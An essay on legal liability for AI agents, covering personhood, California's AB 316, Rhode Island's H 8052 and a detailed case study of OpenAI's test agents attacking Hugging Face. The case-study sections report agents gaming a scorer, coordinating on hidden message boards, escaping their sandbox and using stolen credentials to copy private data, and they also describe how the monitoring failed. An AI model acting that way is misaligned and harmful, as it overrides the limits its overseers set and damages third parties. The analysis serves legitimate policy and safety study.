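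Rivers would make a system a legal person because it can perform the role of one, by representing its surroundings, pursuing aims and making morally significant choices with enough understanding and control. The proposal does not require the weapon to have full moral agency, and Rivers does not think such a system could be blameworthy. In the thesis, Rivers also argues for giving some rights to sexual robots, but makes no definite claim about AI in general.

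Personhood may not be necessary. Parliament could make armies strictly liable for the harm their weapons do to civilians without treating the weapons as lawbreakers, just as it made keepers liable for harm done by their tigers. Rivers replies in part that a legal duty would mark the deaths as violations rather than accidents. That might matter to the families, though a statute could presumably condemn the attack in other terms.

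Vicarious liability would fall on whoever deploys the system, which in the drug trial means the drug company. Rivers would hold the manufacturer liable separately, under strict liability for defective products. If a weapon obviously malfunctioned, courts would presume that it was defective when the manufacturer sold it and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer could try to prove otherwise, but having warned the buyer would not be enough to avoid liability. Rivers compares it to the maker of a gun that explodes in a soldier's hand, who should pay even if the box mentioned a small chance of explosions. European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats AI systems as products.

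Whether personhood would protect developers depends on the rules that come with it. Shareholders are safe from a company's creditors because the law limits their liability, not simply because the company is a legal person. An employee is also a legal person, yet the employer must pay for many of the employee's wrongs. If a legislature let developers set up each agent as a separate person and limited claims to whatever the agent owned, victims would often get nothing. If it treated the agent as an employee, victims could claim from a solvent company without proving that anyone there was careless.

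A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and rents it out would be hard to place under these rules. It resembles a temporary staffing agency as much as a gun maker, and a court might have to decide whether the developer or the drug company was the employer. Full moral agency would make this even harder. Rivers treats a weapon as both a person and a product, but it would be difficult to keep selling a moral agent as a product, and without a product, manufacturers' strict liability would not apply.

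## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI was their developer, deployer and user. It had trained the agents, given them their task and run them on its own computers, though no human had told them to attack another company. OpenAI therefore had no separate developer or deployer to blame, whereas in the drug trial the developer and the company that rents its agent can each blame the other.

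### The test and the attack

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, and spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

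The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to attack a particular program through a particular flaw, and was told it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the public internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, with more safeguards.

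Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the required way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained high-level access to some of the company's systems and copied private code and data.

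OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. A large share of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI then got in touch, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

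OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most were more interested in learning how to fool the automatic scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

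On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and did not aim to harm Hugging Face. They could have passed without the attack, because they had already worked out the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

### What OpenAI intended and what it knew

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", and there is no evidence that anybody there wanted them to attack a real company. In this, OpenAI differs from the friend who lends a killer his gun. But it did intend much of what made the attack possible, including the agents' skill at hacking, their persistence and the absence of filters. It was testing how well its agents could break into computers, and they broke into computers it had not meant them to attack. The recruiting agent's deceit, by contrast, had nothing to do with what its developer was trying to build.

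OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In early May, during training, an agent that had accidentally been given an impossible task tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Other agents soon began leaving one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents that were taking the ExploitGym test. Staff who responded worked out that the agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents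 reached the internet again the next day.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. It also admits that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

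It seems that nobody at OpenAI foresaw an attack on another company, but several people each had part of the information that might have led them to expect one. The counsellor in the Crumbley case could fairly say that he didn't know about the gun, since the parents had kept that from him. A company can't use the same excuse when one of its teams doesn't tell another, because the company decides how its teams share information. If that excuse were accepted, a company could reduce its responsibility by keeping its security staff from talking to its researchers.

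Most of the evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI researchers did tell them that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's account of the warnings reflects badly on the company, which is a reason to believe it, but it may omit other warnings.

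### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the attack was a surprise. The agents escaped in July through a previously unknown weakness, after OpenAI had closed the ones it had found. The company blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident".

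But OpenAI knew about two of these three things before it restarted the tests. It had trained the model to be persistent, and its staff had seen the message board. It could have found out about the third by counting the tasks that no model had ever solved before it set thousands of agents to work on them. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Leaving out the unsolved tasks would have removed most of the pressure to cheat.

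The size of the test also made an escape more likely. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least one would probably find a way out even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding it alone, and it could then tell the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

How foreseeable the attack was depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. But by 5 July it was surely likely that agents trained to hack would try again to get past their restrictions, and that they might damage someone else's systems if they succeeded. Earlier escapes also counted against the Borstal officers on Brownsea Island. OpenAI did much more than those officers, since it rebuilt the service in two days. But it put the research model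 back into the test unchanged, even though it had trained that model during the same weeks in which agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. Under a rule like the one for animals with known dangerous characteristics, OpenAI's knowledge of how its agents behaved could make it liable even if the rebuilt service was an adequate barrier.

The attack also falls within the risk that OpenAI's precautions were meant to reduce. The company says its controls were designed to prevent, among other things, "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". If OpenAI applied them carelessly, it could hardly argue under section 34 of the American *Restatement* that an intrusion into another company's network was a different kind of harm from the one it was guarding against.

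OpenAI could reply that it was testing for dangerous abilities before anyone outside could use them, as a careful developer should. If companies had to pay for every accident in testing, some might test less. This is a serious objection to strict liability, but a weaker defence of the decision to restart so soon. The model that did most of the damage was not meant for release, so no customer was waiting for it. Waiting a few weeks would have slowed OpenAI's research somewhat, and the company might have used the time to find out why its agents kept escaping.

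### What the agents recognised

The records that Wijk and colleagues read show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

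One agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. But such concerns rarely made much difference. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

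The agents could state the relevant moral reasons, and at least one acted on them, but this does not show that they were moral agents who behaved badly. The models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they could produce the right words without being able to answer for what they did. The agent that refused was probably a copy of the same model as most of those that joined in. If so, its character was no better than theirs, and it presumably refused because it had read different messages or because its reasoning had, by chance, gone differently.

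The case of Diana and Ernie suggests that an agent's moral agency reduces its creator's responsibility only if it makes the harm harder to foresee or control. Here the agents wrote down their awareness, which made the harm easier to detect. OpenAI now has a system that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans, and it says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer that can read its agent's reasoning about whether an attack is ethical has much less excuse for being surprised by the attack.

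### How OpenAI had shaped the agents

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing a hidden copy. The agent gained access to the copy and submitted it as its own work, and the training process rewarded this. The agents also learned to interfere with systems outside their tasks, and they increasingly shared information they were not supposed to.

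Nobody at OpenAI meant to teach any of this. The company was like a school that gives prizes for high marks but leaves its exams unsupervised. The school does not want its pupils to cheat, but it has given them a reason to, and it is partly to blame if cheating becomes a habit. OpenAI had also been studying this problem for a decade, and the 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tests had shown that such cheating could lead to sabotage.

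OpenAI says it fixes the great majority of the loopholes it finds, and that checking every task in such large training runs is hard. It also says it often wants agents to take clever shortcuts. These are good reasons to think that no developer could have completely trained away the tendency to exploit loopholes, but they are also reasons to expect some of it to remain and to guard against it.

OpenAI had other means of control that it did not use. In experiments after the attack, the models were more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the task when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. Filters that block hacking would have defeated the purpose of the test, but clear instructions to stay within bounds might not have.

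### Who should bear the cost

The agents have no money to pay compensation, and OpenAI had no customer to share liability with. Other people did contribute to the attack. The software that OpenAI used to isolate its agents had flaws, some Hugging Face users had left credentials publicly exposed, and Hugging Face had its own security weaknesses. A court might reduce Hugging Face's compensation if it had been careless about security. But an employee who leaves the keys in a bulldozer isn't liable for everything a vandal does with it, and unlike OpenAI, none of these people knew that agents had already escaped from a test.

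OpenAI did make some sacrifice to stop the danger. By 25 July it had shut down the research model and stopped training it. It did not need to close ChatGPT as well, because the attack had come from agents in a test that OpenAI could stop separately.

The law professor Gabriel Weil notes that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work. The law is much less clear for an AI agent. Ryan Calo, another law professor, doubts in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to have been at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. OpenAI was far from certain that its agents would break into Hugging Face.

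Calo's definition is demanding. Lawyers often call someone reckless for consciously ignoring a serious risk, even if the harm is far from certain. By the lawyers' definition, OpenAI came closest to recklessness when it restarted the tests on 7 July. But it had just closed every weakness it knew of, which suggests that it underestimated the danger rather than simply ignoring it.

A civil claim would be easier, but experts disagree about what Hugging Face should have to prove. Matthew Tokson, who also teaches law, says that some people want companies to be strictly liable when an agent "totally breaks out" and does damage. Others would ask whether the company was negligent or whether the accident was unavoidable. Calo predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts will not impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.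 Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI's testing, monitoring or safeguards were unreasonable.

Calo's prediction may well be right, but usefulness is a better reason to exempt chatbots from strict liability than to exempt this test. Millions of people use AI models every day, but setting tens of thousands of agents to practise hacking with their filters off is an unusual danger, like keeping a tiger. Strict liability could cover tests of that kind without covering everything a developer does.

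A negligence case would probably depend on the advice not to stop the test on 27 June and the decision to restart on 7 July. Proving why the agents acted as they did might be less important. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. The same inference seems reasonable when a hacking test ends inside another company's computers. California's AB 316 also rules out the agents' autonomy as a defence.

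Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of legal precedent, but later defendants could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he says. But according to OpenAI's own report, its agents had been getting past their restrictions since May, which weakens the excuse even for OpenAI. The serious harm to another company was new in July. A court that asks only whether any AI agent had ever attacked an outside company in this way will be more lenient than one that asks what OpenAI knew about its own agents.

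Other companies now have even less excuse for failing to foresee that an agent might break into a computer to finish a task. eNCA reports that Anthropic has revealed that three of its models broke into three websites, also during testing. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The harm was trivial, but this agent was carrying out an ordinary user's innocent request, whereas OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test.

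Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after the attack that the company would not take legal action "at this time", and called on lawmakers to address this kind of risk. By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Axios takes this as a sign of possible investigations under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. Such investigations would not depend on Hugging Face suing, which matters because a company that works closely with AI developers may have business reasons not to take one of them to court, even if it has a good case.

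### Hackers, products or civilizations

After the two reports came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in his essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three successive civilizations of agents at OpenAI. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes some of his language, including "brave comrades" and an AI "delighted" by an "underground brotherhood". The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that neither report uses the word "civilizations".

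Critics objected that such language understates OpenAI's responsibility. According to The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, the choice of words can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint about headlines that said the machines had gone rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that attributing autonomy or intent to the models is "a convenient framing" for OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful while excusing the company. She thinks OpenAI neglected basic engineering that could have prevented the incident.

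Patel's language also has defenders. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that people can predict what AI systems will do much better by treating them as human-like. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the story was compelling because people could understand it. Even the investigators write that agents volunteered for risky experiments and put pressure on one another, and it would be hard to describe 70,000 messages without such verbs.

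Goedecke and the critics could both be right, since a description can be useful for predicting behaviour and still be misleading about blame. But if Goedecke is right, the attack was more foreseeable than OpenAI suggests. Anybody who thinks of the agents as people with an impossible exam, plenty of time and a way to pass notes will expect them to cheat, and OpenAI could have thought of them that way before the attack.

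The more serious problem with Patel's story may be that it leaves OpenAI's own actions in the background. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, quotes its claim that "over three months at OpenAI, three consecutive secret AI civilizations got started". That sentence presents OpenAI only as the place where things happened, and doesn't mention anyone training the agents, switching off their filters or restarting the test.

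Dull language can have the same effect. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". This presents the company whose agents carried out the attack and the company they attacked as partners dealing with a common problem, though it doesn't treat the agents as people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls and took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is true, but it leaves out who decided what the controls should be.

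### Whether blaming the machine protects the company

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* offers some evidence about whether people who blame an AI system blame its makers less. British and American volunteers read a short story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame.

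In the first study, 50 people read about a user who merely asked the AI to make money. They gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, compared three versions of the story:

| What the user and the AI decide | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
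| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

People therefore blamed the user much less once the AI chose the means, which is roughly what Khlaaf and The Verge fear. Giving the AI even more independence made almost no further difference. If this pattern holds more widely, describing the agents as a civilization rather than a group of schemers may not reduce the blame on the company much further.

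The fourth study, with about 160 participants, added a developer. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from its tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In the other, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. They did not judge it significantly less harshly for skipping the tests than for ignoring the results. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user most when the user had asked only for money.

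The AI's ratings hardly changed, which is some evidence that people can blame the machine without blaming the developer less. They seem quite willing to hold both responsible. In the first study, the average blame ratings add up to 123, so the volunteers were not dividing a fixed amount between the AI and the user.

However, the study does not test the critics' claim directly. The versions of the story differed in what people and machines did, and the developer's conduct changed along with the AI's independence. A proper test would give everyone the same facts about the Hugging Face attack, but describe it to half of them in terms of civilizations and to the other half in terms of a company's software. It would also have to account for OpenAI being both the user who set the test and the developer who built the agents. In the experiments, people were fairly lenient with a user who set an innocent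 goal and fairly harsh with a developer who neglected safety. OpenAI did both, so its reputation may depend on which role readers have in mind. Patel's story could help the company by drawing attention away from both roles.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle who is responsible. The researchers say they are describing how people judge, not how they should judge. Participants' average blame rating was about 94 for a human who independently decided to hack the accounts and 74 for an AI that made the same decision. They were perhaps right to blame the AI less, because it understands less. But 74 is still a lot of blame for something that may not be capable of wrongdoing, and a survey cannot show whether it is.

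The volunteers also knew from the story exactly what the user had asked for and whether the developer had run its tests, which a court would have to find out. In the real case, much of the argument is about what OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June and what they should have done about it. Popular opinion will still matter if such a case reaches an American jury, since jurors often decide whether a company took reasonable care and whether its carelessness caused the harm. Hugging Face's lawyers would then have good reason to focus on the people who restarted the test, and OpenAI's lawyers on the agents.

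## California's AB 316 and Rhode Island's liability bill

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously, so a company in OpenAI's position could not defend itself there simply by blaming its agents. A bill proposed in Rhode Island, H 8052, would instead usually make the developer pay if an AI system's conduct would have been a crime or a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) had a human adult done the same.

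### What AB 316 removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) forbids the defence that AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the bill applies to everything from search engines to frontier models.

The defense that AB 316 bars comes from the rule that an independent cause can break the chain of causation between negligence and an injury. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for members voting on the final text, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on a navigation system to save money. A car using the system comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian should win a negligence claim unless a court treats the system's decision to accelerate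 as an independent cause, an exception that AB 316 removes.

No defendant seems to have won a case with this defense. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions one attempt, in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a tribunal ordered it to pay him $812.02. The chatbot only gave wrong information on the airline's own website, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat an agent that breaks into someone else's computer.

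The bill's two sponsors wanted to act before a harder case arose. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), told California's governor that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so victims would get nothing if companies could blame the AI. It compared the developer to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame for a bite to the dog. AB 316 does not go as far as English law, under which the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous may have to pay even without having been negligent.

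### What AB 316 leaves

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, a clarification legislators added on 2 September 2025. TechNet, a network of technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might otherwise exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Children's Advocacy Institute said the amendments had removed the opposition, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents on 3 September. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records that the Assembly approved the amended bill 78 to 0.

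The amendment makes it harder to tell what the law forbids. A developer may not argue that its agent decided on its own to do something harmful, but it may argue that no reasonable developer could have expected the agent to do it. Much the same facts would support either argument. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to foreclose the claim that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but the final text expressly protects evidence about foreseeability, and judges will presumably follow the text.

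If they do, AB 316 comes close to Frowe's view of intervening agency. The agent's choice does not release the developer, but what the developer could foresee still matters. Section 34 of the American *Restatement* would lead to similar results.

Developers may find it increasingly hard to argue that they could not foresee an agent pursuing its goal by unwanted means, because legislators use examples of this to explain what AI is. The privacy committee's analysis describes a system that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was training to play a boat-racing game. The system learned to score points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire instead of finishing the race.

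TechNet also objected that AB 316 would create strict liability. The committee correctly replied that the bill does not change the basis for liability. Even a supporter of the bill, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that it would not make it easier for victims to prove their case and that California needed a fuller liability law. The volunteers in the drug trial would still have to show that the developer was careless, or find an existing ground for strict liability.

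Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had a better objection, which was that AB 316 bars a defense before anyone has settled when plaintiffs may sue. The law does leave much unsettled, including whether an AI agent counts as a product. But a legislature can reasonably rule out one bad argument before it resolves the rest.

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 so far. This is unsurprising, since only nine months have passed and companies facing AI claims have mostly relied on other defences, such as free speech. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicts fewer disputes and earlier settlements, while the state Senate's appropriations committee thought more victims might sue. Both could be right, since people are more likely to sue if they expect the other side to settle.

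### Rhode Island's bill, clause by clause

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) defines AI in almost the same words as California's law. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one, which would cover a dentist who fine-tunes a small chatbot on her own leaflets.

The Rhode Island bill's main clause makes developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", except in defamation cases. It applies only if the AI system caused the injury by conduct that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had engaged in it. If a delivery robot swerves to avoid a child and dents a parked car, the developer would owe nothing, because a careful human driver might have done the same. The keeper of an elephant would be liable for the same damage even if the animal had swerved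 to avoid a child.

The developer is not liable under this clause if the user intended the harmful conduct or caused it by negligence. The same applies if an intermediary that fine-tuned the system, built software around it or otherwise modified it was at fault in either way. Since the absence of such fault is a condition for liability, the victim may have to prove that a user she has never met was not negligent. Even slight negligence by the user seems to release the developer from strict liability if it caused the conduct.

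Many torts and crimes require a mental state such as intent. If an agent sends false invoices, the court would ask whether a person sending them in similar circumstances would have meant to deceive. If so, the court would presume that the agent had the same intent unless the developer persuaded it otherwise. The developer could perhaps use the agent's records to show that it had copied the figures from a faulty spreadsheet, but could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states. Records can also count against the developer. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote down that Hugging Face was outside their task, which would have hurt OpenAI's defense.

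Finally, developers have two "absolute" defences. A developer is not liable if its system met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. It is also not liable for a "capabilities failure", in which the system performs worse than the user expected but does nothing that would be a tort or a crime in a human. For example, a developer would not be liable if a firm used its agent to reduce a tax bill and the agent, acting honestly, found no savings.

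These defences add little to the main clause, which already requires conduct that would be wrongful in a human, but they matter because they also bar claims under existing law. Suppose a hospital's AI system is as careful as an average nurse, but its developer knew of a cheap correction that would have prevented a patient's death and did not make it. Today the family could sue the developer for negligence. Under H 8052, which TechNet opposes as too strict, the developer could apparently defeat that claim by showing that its system was as careful as an average nurse.

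### The 2025 version

H 8052 revised *H 5224* (2025), an earlier Rhode Island bill by the same lead sponsor, Representative Lauren Carson. The earlier bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with copies and modified versions of them. It protected only people who were not using the model. Its defences applied only to strict liability, so the patient's family could still have sued for negligence.

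| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Very large models and their derivatives | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | Non-users only | Anyone injured |
| When the user's role releases the developer from strict liability | The user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| Effect of the two defences | They defeat strict liability | They defeat negligence claims as well |

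H 8052 improves the rule about users. Under H 5224, the developer would have escaped strict liability whenever the user could reasonably have anticipated the misbehaviour. As more agents misbehaved and more users read about it, developers would have been strictly liable less often. Under H 8052, the test is whether the user was negligent, so a user who knows that agents sometimes misbehave and takes sensible precautions does not release the developer from strict liability.

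Neither bill appears to have become law. H 5224 did not pass, so Carson introduced a new bill, H 8052, in 2026. BillTrack50, a service that tracks American bills, records that a committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026. In Rhode Island, this often stops a bill for the year. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H 8052 and mistakenly told the committee that it was limited to harm to non-users, a limit that appeared only in the 2025 version.

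### The employee comparison

Gabriel Weil, who compared OpenAI's agents with employees, publicly supported the 2025 bill. He explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that an employer is vicariously liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even if it took care in hiring, training and instructing them.

That liability does not extend to AI agents because, as Rivers argued about autonomous weapons, a system without legal duties cannot commit a tort. Rivers and the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* both consider creating real duties. H 8052 avoids creating such duties by using as its test what the law would conclude if a human had behaved in the same way.

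The institute warns that this kind of fiction may hide important differences between humans and AI systems. For example, an agent looking for bargains might check a small shop's prices ten thousand times a minute and crash its website. No human shopper could do that, so it is hard to say what a human who did it would have intended.

California and Rhode Island treat an AI system's agency in opposite ways. California's AB 316 stops the defendant from using that agency as a defence, so the court looks for carelessness among the humans. Under Rhode Island's H 8052, the claim against the developer depends on the AI's conduct, and the worse that conduct would be in a human, the stronger the claim. H 8052 also stops the developer from using the AI's choice as an excuse, but unlike AB 316, it holds even a careful developer liable.

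Unlike vicarious liability, H 8052 also has no equivalent of the rule that employers are liable only for what employees do in the course of their work. Weil's example is a nightclub that is liable when its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not when the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. He thinks a similar limit would apply to AI systems if they had legal duties. A company would be liable for an agent that broke the law to complete its task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal it had picked up by accident in training.

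That limit would make less sense for developers than for nightclubs, because the developer's training gave the agent its unwanted goal, while the nightclub did not make its bouncer jealous. California's privacy committee foresaw that owners of "rogue AI" might use a similar argument. It would fail under H 8052, because liability under the bill does not depend on whether the agent was doing its job.

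The other difference is who pays. The company that deploys an agent is more like an employer than the developer is. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom Willison (2026) quotes, think the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They were discussing a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. But Google had both built and deployed that system, so the court did not have to choose between developer and deployer.

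When the deployer has done nothing wrong, the developer's greater control over the risk is a good reason to hold the developer liable, as in the comparison with animal keepers. But if only the developer is liable, the deployer has little reason to take more care than negligence law requires.

### TechNet's objections

TechNet (2026) asked Rhode Island's legislators to drop H 8052, arguing that the law usually reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities and should not extend it to a general-purpose technology. Vicarious liability is a counterexample, since a bakery has to pay for its van driver's negligence even if it chose him carefully. Some lawyers also think that advanced AI is dangerous enough to qualify. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro describes a world in which large models do mundane corporate work but occasionally hack infrastructure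 and scam ordinary people. That is a reason to cover frontier models but not a dentist's chatbot, and H 8052 does not distinguish between them.

TechNet also claims that liability regardless of care removes the incentive to invest in safety. This seems wrong for a company that can afford to pay damages. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent $3 million of harm. A developer that has to pay for the harm will want to run the test, even if no other company does and no court would consider skipping it careless. The argument is stronger for a start-up with only $500,000, because it cannot lose more than that. But the threat of a negligence claim would not deter that company much either, and compulsory insurance might help under both rules.

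The objection about open-source models is stronger. A developer that publishes a model could be liable for harm done by a stranger's modified copy if the stranger was not at fault. One could reply that the developer chose to give up control, which is a fair answer to a large laboratory. But a student who publishes a small fine-tuned model can't afford to test it widely and earns nothing from it. The size limits in H 5224 would have protected the student.

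TechNet argues that the presumption about mental states is an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose. Yet courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Jones Walker, a law firm, summarises an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts have always inferred intent from conduct rather than observing a defendant's mental state directly. The presumption also does not require anyone to believe that the agent is conscious or to blame. It determines only whether a company owes money, and a fiction seems acceptable for that purpose if it usually identifies the right cases.

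TechNet thinks there is no clear human standard of care for a model with thousands of uses. But under H 8052, only the function the model was performing when it caused the injury matters. If it was giving advice about medicines, the court can compare it with a pharmacist. Distinguishing a capabilities failure from negligence is harder. A pharmacist who gets a dose badly wrong is often negligent, however hard she was trying, so many mistakes that look like mere incompetence in a machine would still make its developer liable.

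TechNet's last objection is that an injury is hard to trace to a particular development decision. H 8052 would require victims to show that the system's conduct injured them, but not which part of its training led to that conduct. Under negligence, the rule TechNet prefers, a victim does have to connect the injury to something the developer did carelessly.

### An agent that cuts the cloud bill

Suppose a chain of shops rents an agent and tells it to halve the chain's cloud computing bill. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's cloud account, and moves the chain's data processing there. The chain's bill falls as requested, and the supplier loses $300,000 before anyone notices. Nobody told the agent to use the account, and the chain had given it only ordinary access to its own systems.

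Under ordinary negligence law, the supplier's claim might fail before the court considered the developer's conduct, because American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would keep negligence as the basic rule but let victims recover such losses when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This agent behaved that way, since a person who used the password as it did would probably have committed a crime.

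If the court allowed the claim, the supplier would have to show that the developer was careless. That would be fairly easy if the agent had used other people's passwords in tests and the developer had released it anyway. The developer might then argue that the agent's decision to break in was an independent cause of the loss.

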